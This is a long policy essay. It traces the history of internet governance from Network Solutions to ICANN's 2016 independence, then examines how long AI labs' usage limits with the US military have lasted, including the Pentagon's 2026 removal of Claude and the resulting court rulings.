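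In January 1993 the NSF began a five-year agreement with a company called Network Solutions to register domain names outside the military and run the main root server. The NSF paid at first, but as demand grew it let the company charge $50 a year for each name, which gave Network Solutions a monopoly over a booming business. Trademark owners were angry because names went to whoever asked first, and strangers had registered avis.com and mcdonalds.com.

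In 1996 Postel proposed up to 50 new registries, which could compete with Network Solutions and run as many as 150 new top-level domains in total. After much criticism, a committee of engineers, trademark experts and international organizations produced a smaller plan for seven new domains and a council of private registrars. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, agreed to hold the signed text of the plan. But Network Solutions would not add any domain to the root without instructions from the NSF, and the NSF had never given such instructions.

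In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of eight of the 13 root servers to take their data from his own machine instead of the one run by Network Solutions. Zittrain (2002) reports in *What's in a Name?*, a review of Mueller's book, that the operators made the change. They were working by informal agreement, without a contract. A spokesperson for Network Solutions said the episode "points to the instability of a system run by volunteers". It also showed that, as late as 1998, a respected individual could redirect most of the root servers by asking.

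### The policy papers of 1998 and the founding of ICANN

In July 1997, President Clinton told the Commerce Department to privatize the domain name system. On 30 January 1998, the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published a proposal known as the Green Paper. Under it, the government would have added up to five new top-level domains before handing the system over to a new nonprofit corporation. NTIA received more than 650 comments, and most commenters wanted the government to leave decisions about new domains to the corporation.

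The White Paper of 10 June 1998 dropped that part of the plan and, according to the ITU, backed away from "substantive regulatory provisions" and set out general principles. NTIA wrote that neither national governments acting as sovereigns nor intergovernmental organizations should take part in managing names and addresses. NTIA wanted the new corporation to be in the United States for stability and because most of the expertise was there. The government hoped to finish the handover before 2000 and called 30 September 2000 the "outside" date.

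That date was in a policy statement that, as NTIA noted on the first page, did not have the force of law, so nobody could sue to enforce it.

Zittrain describes the message to the internet's users as "govern yourself". At meetings over the summer, participants agreed on general rights but agreed little on who would decide disputes. Postel then assembled his own board, "somewhat secretly, somewhat arbitrarily", Mueller recalled in an interview with Hendrix (*What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, 2025). The result was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit founded that fall. Postel died in October, when the new organization most needed his personal authority.

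The Commerce Department recognized ICANN in November on the condition that it create a membership to elect part of its board. The government's power over the root then depended on three agreements.

| Agreement | What it covered | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF (later the Commerce Department) and Network Solutions (later VeriSign), 1993 | Registering names and running the main root server | September 1998 | Still in force, with changes, in 2014 |
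| Commerce Department and ICANN, memorandum of 1998 | Tasks ICANN had to finish before the handover | September 2000 | Extended repeatedly, until 2009 |
| Commerce Department and ICANN, contract of 2000 | Allocating addresses and coordinating changes to the root | Short, renewable terms | Renewed until September 2016 |

No one could change the root file without the department's approval. The National Research Council's *Signposts in Cyberspace* (2005) distinguished stewardship, meaning final authority over key decisions, from day-to-day management. ICANN handled most of the management, while the government kept the stewardship.

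### Why the deadline slipped by sixteen years

The first explanation is that ICANN wasn't ready. Peter Guerrero of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, testified in June 2002 that the transition was well behind schedule. His testimony, *Internet Management* (Guerrero 2002), credited ICANN with increasing competition. It had certified more than 180 companies to register domain names, and the price had fallen from $50 a year to $10 or less. But ICANN had signed agreements with none of the root server operators and only two of the roughly 240 country domains.

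The elections went badly as well. About 34,000 people voted for five board members in October 2000, but only 130 voted in the race for Africa's seat. Several winners were critics of ICANN. Mueller says the rest of the board isolated them, and ICANN later abolished the elections. Zittrain, who had helped to design the membership, came to doubt that a scattered global electorate could restrain the board, because one organized campaign could capture the vote. Mueller had wanted elections and still regards their loss as an evasion of accountability. Both men took part in these events, but they agree that ICANN never found a way to answer to its users. In February 2002 ICANN's president said the organization would fail without fundamental reform and proposed that governments choose some board members.

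The Commerce Department caused some of the delay. It alone could decide when ICANN was ready, and it had not assessed ICANN's progress in writing since mid-1999. Officials told Guerrero they were reluctant to comment because other countries might think the department was directing ICANN. In August 2000, two months before the election, officials removed the two tasks on membership from the agreement. With one judge, no published assessments and changing requirements, the delay could continue indefinitely.

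By 2005 the government no longer presented its role as transitional. Before a United Nations summit at which other governments planned to challenge American control, NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005) announced that the United States would "maintain its historic role" in approving changes to the root. In 2008 the Commerce Department treated its transition agreement with ICANN as separate from its authority over the root, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *US Will Not Give Up Oversight of Internet Domain Name Root Zone* (2008). The agreement could therefore end without affecting that authority. CircleID's *US in Control of Internet Root Zone* reported that the department had no plans even to discuss changing its role in the root.

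The policy changed after 2012. At an ITU conference that December, other governments attacked the United States for promoting private, nongovernmental management while keeping special power over ICANN. Mueller believes this persuaded the Obama administration to give up that power. Six months later, Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's global surveillance. American control of ICANN had nothing to do with that surveillance, as Mueller says, but the two became politically linked, and Brazil and European governments pressed the United States to withdraw.

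In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up its role, which it said everyone had expected to be temporary. It set conditions, including broad support and a secure, open system, and refused to hand its role to governments or an intergovernmental organization. ICANN also had to rewrite its bylaws and make its board accountable. Republicans led by Senator Ted Cruz argued that the plan would surrender the internet to Russia and China, but they could not stop it in Congress. The contract expired on 30 September 2016, exactly sixteen years after the "outside" date.

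The Internet Governance Project's *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), which summarizes Mueller's later history, attributes the long period of American control partly to ICANN's instability and poor accountability. This is probably right about the first few years but explains the later years less well, because ICANN's accountability still needed a complete overhaul in 2014. The government could have offered independence in exchange for reform in 2002, as it later did. By 2014 keeping control was causing more diplomatic trouble, and giving it up had become the better way to resist proposals for a United Nations role.

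The temporary arrangement lasted eight times as long as planned, then ended in two and a half years once the party with the power to end it wanted to. That is strong inertia but not lock-in, since leaving proved quite easy. The contract's short terms helped, because the government could end its role by letting the contract expire, without a new law, and opponents had to win a vote to prevent that.

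### Whether compatibility explains what lasted

The military stopped running the network and the ban on commercial traffic ended, but the protocols lasted, as did the practice of coordinating names and addresses through agreements with private bodies. Their survival may have little to do with institutions. Guerrero testified that nobody enforces the protocols, but a computer that departs from them risks losing the ability to communicate with the others, so the rules are "essentially self-enforcing". This is an unusually pure case of the coordination effect that Arthur described. If that effect explains everything that lasted, the internet is weak evidence on whether contracts or government policies last.

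The objection that compatibility kept the protocols in place is convincing from the late 1980s on, but it cannot explain how TCP/IP got its start. In 1981 compatibility favored NCP, which every machine on ARPANET already used. The Defense Department nevertheless ordered a switch to TCP/IP by a set deadline. Compatibility keeps a standard in place once enough people have adopted it, but an authority that controls the network while it is small can choose the standard.

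The root is a harder case. Zittrain argues that two competing roots would cause confusion, because the same name could lead to different places. No law forbids alternative roots, and a few companies have offered them, but hardly anyone has switched. According to Zittrain, Mueller is less sure and sees no easy choice between the convenience of one root and the benefits of competition. If Zittrain is right, the internet needs a single root, and therefore someone to maintain it.

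The need for a central keeper does not determine who it is. SRI, Postel, Network Solutions and ICANN all held part of the job within 25 years, and the plan that the ITU was ready to hold would have given it to another body. Malcic argues that the engineers who built a hierarchy of names also created the habit of central authority that ICANN inherited. This is a plausible account of why someone had to be at the top, but a hierarchy of names works equally well under a treaty organization or a government office. The choice of a private American corporation, under contract to the Commerce Department, came from the politics of 1998.

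The need for compatibility then made that choice hard to reverse. Anyone who wanted to replace ICANN later had to persuade the world's network operators to switch together, or risk splitting the internet. The United States could withdraw in 2016 because nobody else had to change anything. ICANN remained a California corporation, the root stayed where it was, and ordinary users noticed nothing. An institution can become as hard to replace as a technical standard if it controls something everyone must share when the number of users starts to grow quickly.

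Limits on how a military may use AI have no such protection, because two Pentagon offices can buy models under different terms and still exchange the results. The internet's protocols are therefore a poor precedent for those limits. The NSF's ban on commercial traffic is a closer one, because it was also a rule about use that depended on a sponsor's control of supply. It ended within about eight years. Hegseth's demand for systems whose components the military can swap could produce something more like TCP/IP. If many weapons and planning tools come to rely on one way of connecting to AI models, that interface could outlast every contract signed in 2026, along with its designers' choices about which controls to include.

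## How long terms between AI labs and the military have lasted

AI labs and the US military have been making and breaking terms since 2017, so AI has a short history to compare with those of radio, the telephone and the internet. The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 gives a rough idea of how hard it is for a military to stop using a lab's AI.

### Google's pledge and the bans at OpenAI and Meta

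The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage with machine learning, and Google joined that year. After the staff protests that Leung describes, Google told employees in June 2018 that it would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and recruitment.

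That exception turned out to be wide. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. In December 2022 it accepted a share of the replacement, a contract worth up to $9 billion, while its principles still contained the same bans. Google removed the bans on 4 February 2025. Executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should win it. Fifteen months later Google was one of the eight companies cleared for classified networks.

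OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses by March 2023. The company deleted those words in January 2024 but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. It had already begun helping DARPA with a contest on defending software, work that OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists as part of its record with the Pentagon. In December 2024 it agreed to help the weapons maker Anduril improve defenses against drones.

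Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download and run them. Its license banned all military use from July 2023 until November 2024, when Meta made an exception for American agencies and their contractors. By then, researchers linked to the Chinese army had published work on a military tool built on Llama. Meta could not stop people who already had the weights from using them for military purposes.

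The table adds these settlements to the Pentagon agreements of 2025 and 2026.

| Settlement | Dates | Lifespan | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's work on Project Maven | 2017 to March 2019 | About a year and a half | Staff protests |
| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | June 2018 to February 2025 | 6 years and 8 months | Google's own decision, citing global competition |
| OpenAI's ban on military use | By March 2023 to January 2024 | At least 9 months | OpenAI's interest in defense work |
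| Meta's ban on military use of Llama, for US agencies | July 2023 to November 2024 | 15 months | Meta's own decision |
| Anthropic's 2025 agreement, with its two limits | July 2025 to February 2026 | 7 months of a two-year term | The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses |
| OpenAI's first wording for classified networks | 27 February to 2 March 2026 | 3 days | Protests by users and staff |
| OpenAI's amended wording | Since March 2026 | 9 months so far | No known change |
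| Hegseth's order to require "any lawful use" | Since January 2026 | 11 months so far | Still in force |
| Classified-network terms of eight companies | Since May 2026 | 7 months so far | No known change |

### Who ended the terms

Google's pledge is the only limit in the table that certainly lasted more than two years, and for most of that time it restricted Google little. The military had no strong reason to want Google's language models before ChatGPT made such products popular at the end of 2022. The pledge was also Google's own rule, so it needed no customer's agreement and there was no contract to renegotiate. By the time it became a serious restriction, the staff who had won it had lost influence. In April 2024 Google fired dozens of workers after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

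Google, OpenAI and Meta had loosened their own rules, but Anthropic's terms ended because the Pentagon rejected them. Tillipman notes that, according to Anthropic, its Pentagon contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons among their uses. The Pentagon was therefore rejecting limits it had already worked under.

Pressure from staff and customers got Google out of Maven and led OpenAI to add its surveillance clauses within days. The 2018 success at Google lasted less than seven years, and the OpenAI clauses are too recent to judge.

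The subjects in dispute have hardly changed. Google's 2018 pledge covered weapons and surveillance, Anthropic refused those two uses in 2026, and OpenAI's published clauses cover both. This resembles Collier and Munck's example of Argentina, where governments fell but the conflict that brought them down continued in the same form.

The military also kept getting the technology. When Google left Maven, the Pentagon carried on with other companies, and Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, through which Claude reached classified work. Google's refusal seems to have changed the Pentagon's suppliers more than its actions. The 2018 protest may have had a lasting effect by removing a powerful competitor from a program in which Palantir became central, but Palantir might well have won that place anyway, because Google's part was the narrow task of analyzing images.

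### The seven months it took to remove Claude

In February 2026, Claude was the only large language model the Pentagon could use in classified settings, according to *The Cost of Conscience* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). One official told Axios, about separating from Claude, "It will be an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" (quoted in Malwarebytes, 2026).

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said that replacing one model with another is simple. But staff had to disconnect Claude from each tool that used it, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes "months and months and months". People who had learned to spot Claude's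 typical mistakes also had to learn those of the new model. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for the old errors while the new model made different ones.

The removal went roughly as she predicted. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month just to begin replacing Claude in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. On 10 September, after the six months Trump had allowed were over, Michael said 90% of the classified work had been moved.

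On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (reprinted in Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). According to a Chinese summary by 吳 (2026), *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, the BBC's sources said that the military had used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. That is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that all the Maven work had moved months earlier, unless Claude was helping with Iran through some other system. A former defense official told the BBC that such tools are not plug and play and that removing them is painful.

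The whole removal took a little over seven months, about five weeks longer than planned, in the middle of a war. That is a real drawback, but much of the delay probably had little to do with Claude. OpenAI announced on 9 February that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, and it went live on 31 August after months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Adding the platform's first OpenAI chatbot therefore took nearly seven months too. Both delays look typical of Pentagon approvals, which Hegseth's memo was meant to shorten to 30 days.

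Companies outside that process moved faster. Within days of the ban, ten defense firms backed by one investor, J2 Ventures, had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

Anthropic also made its removal easier than it might have been if the company had resisted. Amodei said he wanted to avoid depriving troops of important tools during major combat and had discussed a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026). How much money the transition cost and whether it caused mistakes are unknown, because the Defense Department declined to discuss the details with Scientific American.

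### Dependence as a reason to break the terms

Reliance on Claude helped to end Anthropic's terms, although the theory of increasing returns suggests that reliance on a product should protect the arrangement around it. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes a podcast in which Michael recalled learning, after the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine. Michael worried about what would happen if the software refused a request during the next raid, and told Hegseth. He said it was a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders, who saw how much they depended on one supplier.

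This can't be the whole explanation, because the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions in the fall of 2025, before the raid. By mid-February it was pressing all four labs to accept all lawful purposes, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). But Michael's account may explain why the demand hardened. The more a military needs a model, the more dangerous any limit on it looks to the people in charge. They may accept a loss to remove the limit, or drop the supplier, while they still can.

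Michael's remedy was to have several suppliers on the same terms: "I want to give them all the same exact terms because I need redundancy." If he succeeds, the military will be able to replace a company more easily, but labs will find it harder to depart from the common terms because any lab that asks for something different will be the exception. Judging by what is public, he has not fully succeeded, since OpenAI has clauses of its own.

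### How far the military now relies on AI

The Pentagon's figures for GenAI.mil show very fast growth, but they don't agree with one another.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June | 1.5 million daily users | Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* |
| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million users | Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* |
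| 22 September | 1.7 million who have ever used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day | Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* |
| 24 September | More than 2 million users in one week | Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* |

The platform cannot have had more users in one week than it had ever had in total. The September total of 1.7 million matches July's, so the official who gave it may have been repeating an old number. The June figure probably counts everyone who had tried the platform, since only a third as many were using it almost daily three months later. The half million figure is the most useful, and equals about one in six of the department's 3 million personnel. Before Trump's second term, only about 80,000 people there used generative AI, according to James Mazol, a deputy under secretary.

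Staff can use a chatbot often without depending on it. An official told Vincent in September that work he could do in 20 minutes at home with Claude took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not connect to his inbox or let him build agents. In April, though, another official had boasted that the workforce had used the platform to create 100,000 agents. Whichever official was right, staff who use a chatbot mainly for office tasks can switch to another with little trouble.

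The military may come to rely more deeply on AI companies. Mazol told the conference audience in Harper's report that the department will extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks and to its most restricted programs, where every replacement must pass a stricter review. More than 100,000 personnel already use Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to another of Harper's reports. Maven kept running while the models inside it changed, which suggests that the Pentagon could find Palantir harder to replace than any lab. Palantir's terms, which outsiders know even less about, would then matter more than the labs'.

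The Pentagon's wish for a model that rarely refuses could also make it harder to switch labs. An off-the-shelf model is easy to replace, but one trained to the military's preferences takes time to reproduce. OpenAI denies having accepted the "minimal refusal rates" clause that Biddle found. If some lab does accept such a clause, the Pentagon will have reason to stay with that lab, and other labs will have reason to offer the same terms.

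### How easily one lab can replace another

In February, when Claude was still the only model on the classified networks, a senior official conceded that competing models were "just behind", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). By September, Michael was claiming that soldiers using Maven liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was defending his own decision, but the lead that had made Claude hard to replace was small to begin with. Any lead in this industry can vanish within months, which Michael gave as his reason for wanting several models.

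The number of approved suppliers on classified networks rose from one to eight in about three months, and GenAI.mil now offers three companies' models. Replacing one approved supplier with another should take much less than seven months, since each has already been through much of the security process. Entry is still slow for other labs, which gives the approved companies some protection as a group. All eight accepted the lawful-use standard, so a new lab that wanted firmer limits would have to get through the approvals and then persuade officials who already have eight suppliers without those limits.

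Models with downloadable weights would weaken the labs further, because the developer could neither withdraw them nor see what the military did with them. The military could change supplier more easily, and safeguards like OpenAI's, which depend on the company running the model itself, would be less useful. Meta's experience with Llama shows that a written ban does little once the weights are out. NVIDIA, one of the eight, publishes such models. Many of the strongest are Chinese, though, and the Pentagon is unlikely to put those on classified networks.

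A shortage of computing capacity could still make suppliers scarce. Stanley told the September conference that this shortage scares him and that he expects it to be hard for both the Pentagon and industry to overcome. If the department cannot find enough computers, it may have to stay with whichever companies can supply them. He proposed using smaller models suited to each task, and these would be easier to replace.

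### What eleven months can show

None of the Pentagon agreements has yet come up for renewal on its original schedule. OpenAI's prototype agreement, for example, runs until the summer of 2027, but it has already changed. The amendment that both sides accepted in February, less than eight months after the original deal, is numbered P00003, which in Pentagon practice marks a third modification.

The survival of the "any lawful use" order so far is weak evidence that it will last. If the order had an even chance of ending in any given year, it would still have about a 53% chance of surviving its first eleven months. If it had a 95% chance of surviving each year, that figure would be about 95%. Its survival therefore favors the more durable case by less than two to one, although the two cases differ greatly over time. After twenty years, the order would have about one chance in a million of still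 being in force in the first case, and more than one in three in the second. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, while the theory of increasing returns predicts that it should fall. Testing that prediction would take settlements of several different ages, and nearly all the existing ones are young.

The Kingsbury Commitment, whose ban on purchases also worked at first, is a warning against reading much into a good first year.

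There is also only one case in which the military has removed a frontier model from its systems. One case cannot show whether switching away from a model is becoming harder or easier, and this one was unusual because the President had ordered the removal and rivals of similar quality were ready to replace it. The table is also likely to be biased, because outsiders tend to learn about terms when people fight over them, so it may be missing quiet arrangements that have lasted for years.

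The next changes may be harder to see. In November 2026 the Pentagon, on Trump's orders, renamed the office that had signed the 2025 agreements. It is now the Super Intelligence Office, and the Pentagon has also redesigned its website. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged the office to publish the kind of information its predecessor used to provide.

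## Whether the terms are passing into law

The Pentagon's current AI agreements will all expire or change. Their terms could outlive them if officials copy the terms into purchasing rules, if judges set precedents that favor one side, or if Congress writes the terms into law. By December 2026 all three had acted, but their actions mostly affected the parties' bargaining power rather than the terms.

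### Purchasing rules for military and civilian agencies

Hegseth's January memo does the most to entrench "any lawful use." If a later secretary canceled it, existing contracts would keep the clause until the parties amended them or let them lapse, but new contracts would no longer have to include it.

The GSA's draft clause for civilian agencies would go further by also barring models from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies. A filter that blocked a lawful request could breach the contract. A lab selling on these terms could hardly offer civilian agencies the kind of safety stack that OpenAI kept in its Pentagon agreement. Civilian agencies do most federal law enforcement inside the United States, so the clause would matter a great deal for domestic surveillance.

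The clause was still a draft when Tillipman described it, and how long it could last would depend on where the GSA put it. The agency can change the terms of its own contracts fairly quickly. Adding the clause to federal acquisition regulations, or removing it later, generally requires a published proposal and a period for public comment. If vendors had to grant irrevocable rights, as some of the rules under development would require, they could not take back the rights they had already granted even if a later administration dropped the clause from new contracts.

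The GSA did not need a new clause to act against Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the GSA suspended Claude on its AI platform on the day of President Trump's post, six months after it and Anthropic had announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government. The law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that the government had issued no government-wide instructions to carry out the President's order. Agencies had acted on a social media post. A California judge suspended the order within a month.

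Congress may leave even more to individual contracts. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate versions of the annual defense authorization act, which sets military policy for the coming year. Section 803 of the House version would limit the use of certain standard clauses in purchases of commercial products. The government usually buys AI models as commercial software, so the parties would have to settle more of the terms themselves.

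### Two designations under two laws

In its two lawsuits, Anthropic challenged what the government had done to it for insisting on its limits. It did not ask a judge in either case to make the military accept them. The Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters on 4 March, each relying on a different law.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
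| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |

The cases went to different courts because the 2018 law lets an excluded company take its case directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

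The difference in wording helps explain the different results. Congress passed Section 3252 because it worried that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An American company that openly refuses a contract term does not fit that description well. The 2018 law is broader, so the government had a better argument under it.

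In both cases the government used an existing law for a new purpose, which Mahoney and Thelen call conversion.

### The California ruling of August 2026

Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts or hacks and wrote that a vendor does not become an adversary by "stubbornly" insisting on particular contract terms. The government argued from Anthropic's hostile public statements that the company might poison a future version of Claude. Lin found no basis for that inference. The Pentagon tests each new model before use and decides when to install it.

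The Pentagon had also skipped steps required by Congress and by the Pentagon's own regulations. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell congressional committees which measures he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

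Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no notice or chance to respond. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin held that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the GSA, had acted unlawfully when they cut Anthropic off. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

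The Pentagon's best argument was that its ordinary power to choose suppliers would not keep Claude out of systems built by other companies, and Claude had in fact reached the military through Palantir. Lin answered that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. But the rule she cited has an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products, which might cover the standard version of Claude, so the government's concern was stronger than she acknowledged. Even so, the Pentagon could have told its contractors which models to use without calling any company a saboteur.

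The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, published *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. In it, the institute's lawyer Joel Thayer agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end a court's review. But he argued that a company cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Lin's ruling does not give Anthropic such a veto, as she wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

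The ruling therefore does not change the contract terms. A lab may ask for limits and criticize the government without being punished for it, but the Pentagon may turn the lab down and buy elsewhere. The ruling is also a weak precedent. It binds the parties, but other judges need not follow it, and a higher court could reverse it.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision of September 2026

The appeals court had been less receptive to Anthropic from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation and saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" on Anthropic's side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

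According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested at the 19 May hearing that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic might be enough to justify the designation. Katsas said that even without the heated language and the disputed "kill switch", the Pentagon would still be worried because "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that does not trust a model can simply decline to buy it. The government's lawyer said the Pentagon had chosen the designation over milder measures because it had to act quickly.

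Katsas wrote the decision of 25 September, and Rao joined it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a risk covered by the law. They also held that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under the 2018 law or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

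Judges know less than defense officials about how much risk an army can accept in wartime, and the 2018 law does not require proof of bad intent. A military that depends on a supplier for each new version of a model also has reason to care about the supplier's intentions. But every lab trains its own models, so if the Pentagon stopped trusting any of the eight companies now on classified networks, the same reasoning could justify excluding it.

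Judge Karen Henderson, who had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that it did, but the summary almost certainly omits a "not", since that argument would have put her on the majority's side.

The decision does not require any company to accept "any lawful use", and the judges did not rule on the Pentagon's terms. But the decision adds to the chilling effect on other labs, because a long public dispute over terms could become part of the case for excluding a company. This could help the Pentagon's terms last.

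A future secretary could withdraw the designation with a letter, but the legal interpretation behind it would be harder to change. Later panels of the D.C. Circuit have to follow it unless the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it, or Congress amends the law. Under the 2018 law, a company would challenge its own exclusion in the same court.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and the California ruling.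 Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarized Anthropic's warning that American companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

The secretary still needs a factual basis that a court can examine, so "virtually unchecked" is an exaggeration. But the secretary could easily find another basis like the one the majority accepted.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing. In three major cases since 2018, it reversed panels that had sided with the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts rehear few of their decisions. Wide interest in the case may help Anthropic. The court's docket lists briefs supporting the company from 149 former judges, former heads of the military services, Catholic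 theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government.

The court had not ruled on the petition for rehearing when Morse wrote on 20 November, and the September decision remained in force. By then the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, and a victory for Anthropic would not oblige it to start again. The ruling may matter more to the next lab that wants an exception than to Anthropic.

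### Directive 3000.09 and the Senate committee's framework

Congress could settle the substance of the dispute by deciding which military uses of AI are lawful. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defense authorization act, including rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) compares these rules with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons.

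| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The Pentagon | Congress |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", without a clear definition | The same standard, plus "ultimate human responsibility" and specific means of control |
| Approval of new weapons | A review process under Pentagon policy | The same process as a legal duty, with criteria for testing |
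| Domestic surveillance | Outside its scope | Some protection, but less specific than in several other bills |

The draft would turn a vague standard into design requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record how it selected targets and give operators enough data to monitor it. The Pentagon would also have to maintain a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The draft would ban the use of AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from helping to target one, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June.

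These requirements are weaker than the limit Anthropic wanted. Under the Senate draft, a weapon could apparently select and engage targets by itself if an operator could watch and stop it. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

In other respects the draft would do more than a contract could. Its rules would apply to the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. It would also strengthen OpenAI's published clause on weapons, which depends on a requirement for human control, because the Pentagon could no longer remove that requirement on its own.

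The contracts would keep the Pentagon's preferred phrase, "any lawful use", but it would permit less because legislation would replace part of what the labs were trying to negotiate. This could make the phrase more durable, since the Pentagon could tell a lab that Congress had already decided what the limits should be.

The draft had support from both parties. It largely followed a bill that two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on 8 June, and the committee's Republican majority accepted the language. It also included much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's part as keeping human authority over lethal force. Rules that both parties have backed are less likely to disappear when control of Congress changes.

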